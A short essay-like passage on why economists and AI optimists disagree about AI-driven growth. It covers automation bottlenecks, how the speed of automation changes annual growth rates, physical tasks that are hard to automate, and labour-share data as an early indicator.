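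*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. But a low elasticity limits growth only while some essential tasks remain hard to automate. The main disagreement is therefore about how soon AI and robots will be able to do nearly all of those tasks, and how soon firms will use them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) says that growth can't accelerate until the vast majority of bottlenecks are gone. Forecasts of 30% growth assume this will happen within one or two decades.

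The speed of automation affects growth even if some bottlenecks never disappear. If making half of all tasks almost free doubles output, that gain adds about 15% a year when spread over five years, 4.7% over fifteen and 1.4% over fifty. A forecaster can therefore accept the economists' limit on the total gain and still expect very fast growth for a while.

Progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence of how fast the rest of the economy will automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include rewiring an old building and looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight. Robots would have to learn such work, and factories would have to build them in large numbers. Past automation was slow, which supports the lower forecasts, but it mostly used machines designed for a single job, whereas developers expect AI systems to learn many jobs at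 once.

National statistics should show fairly soon whether the developers are right. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, almost four percentage points a year. Nordhaus measured a shift from labour to capital of about half a point a year after 2000.
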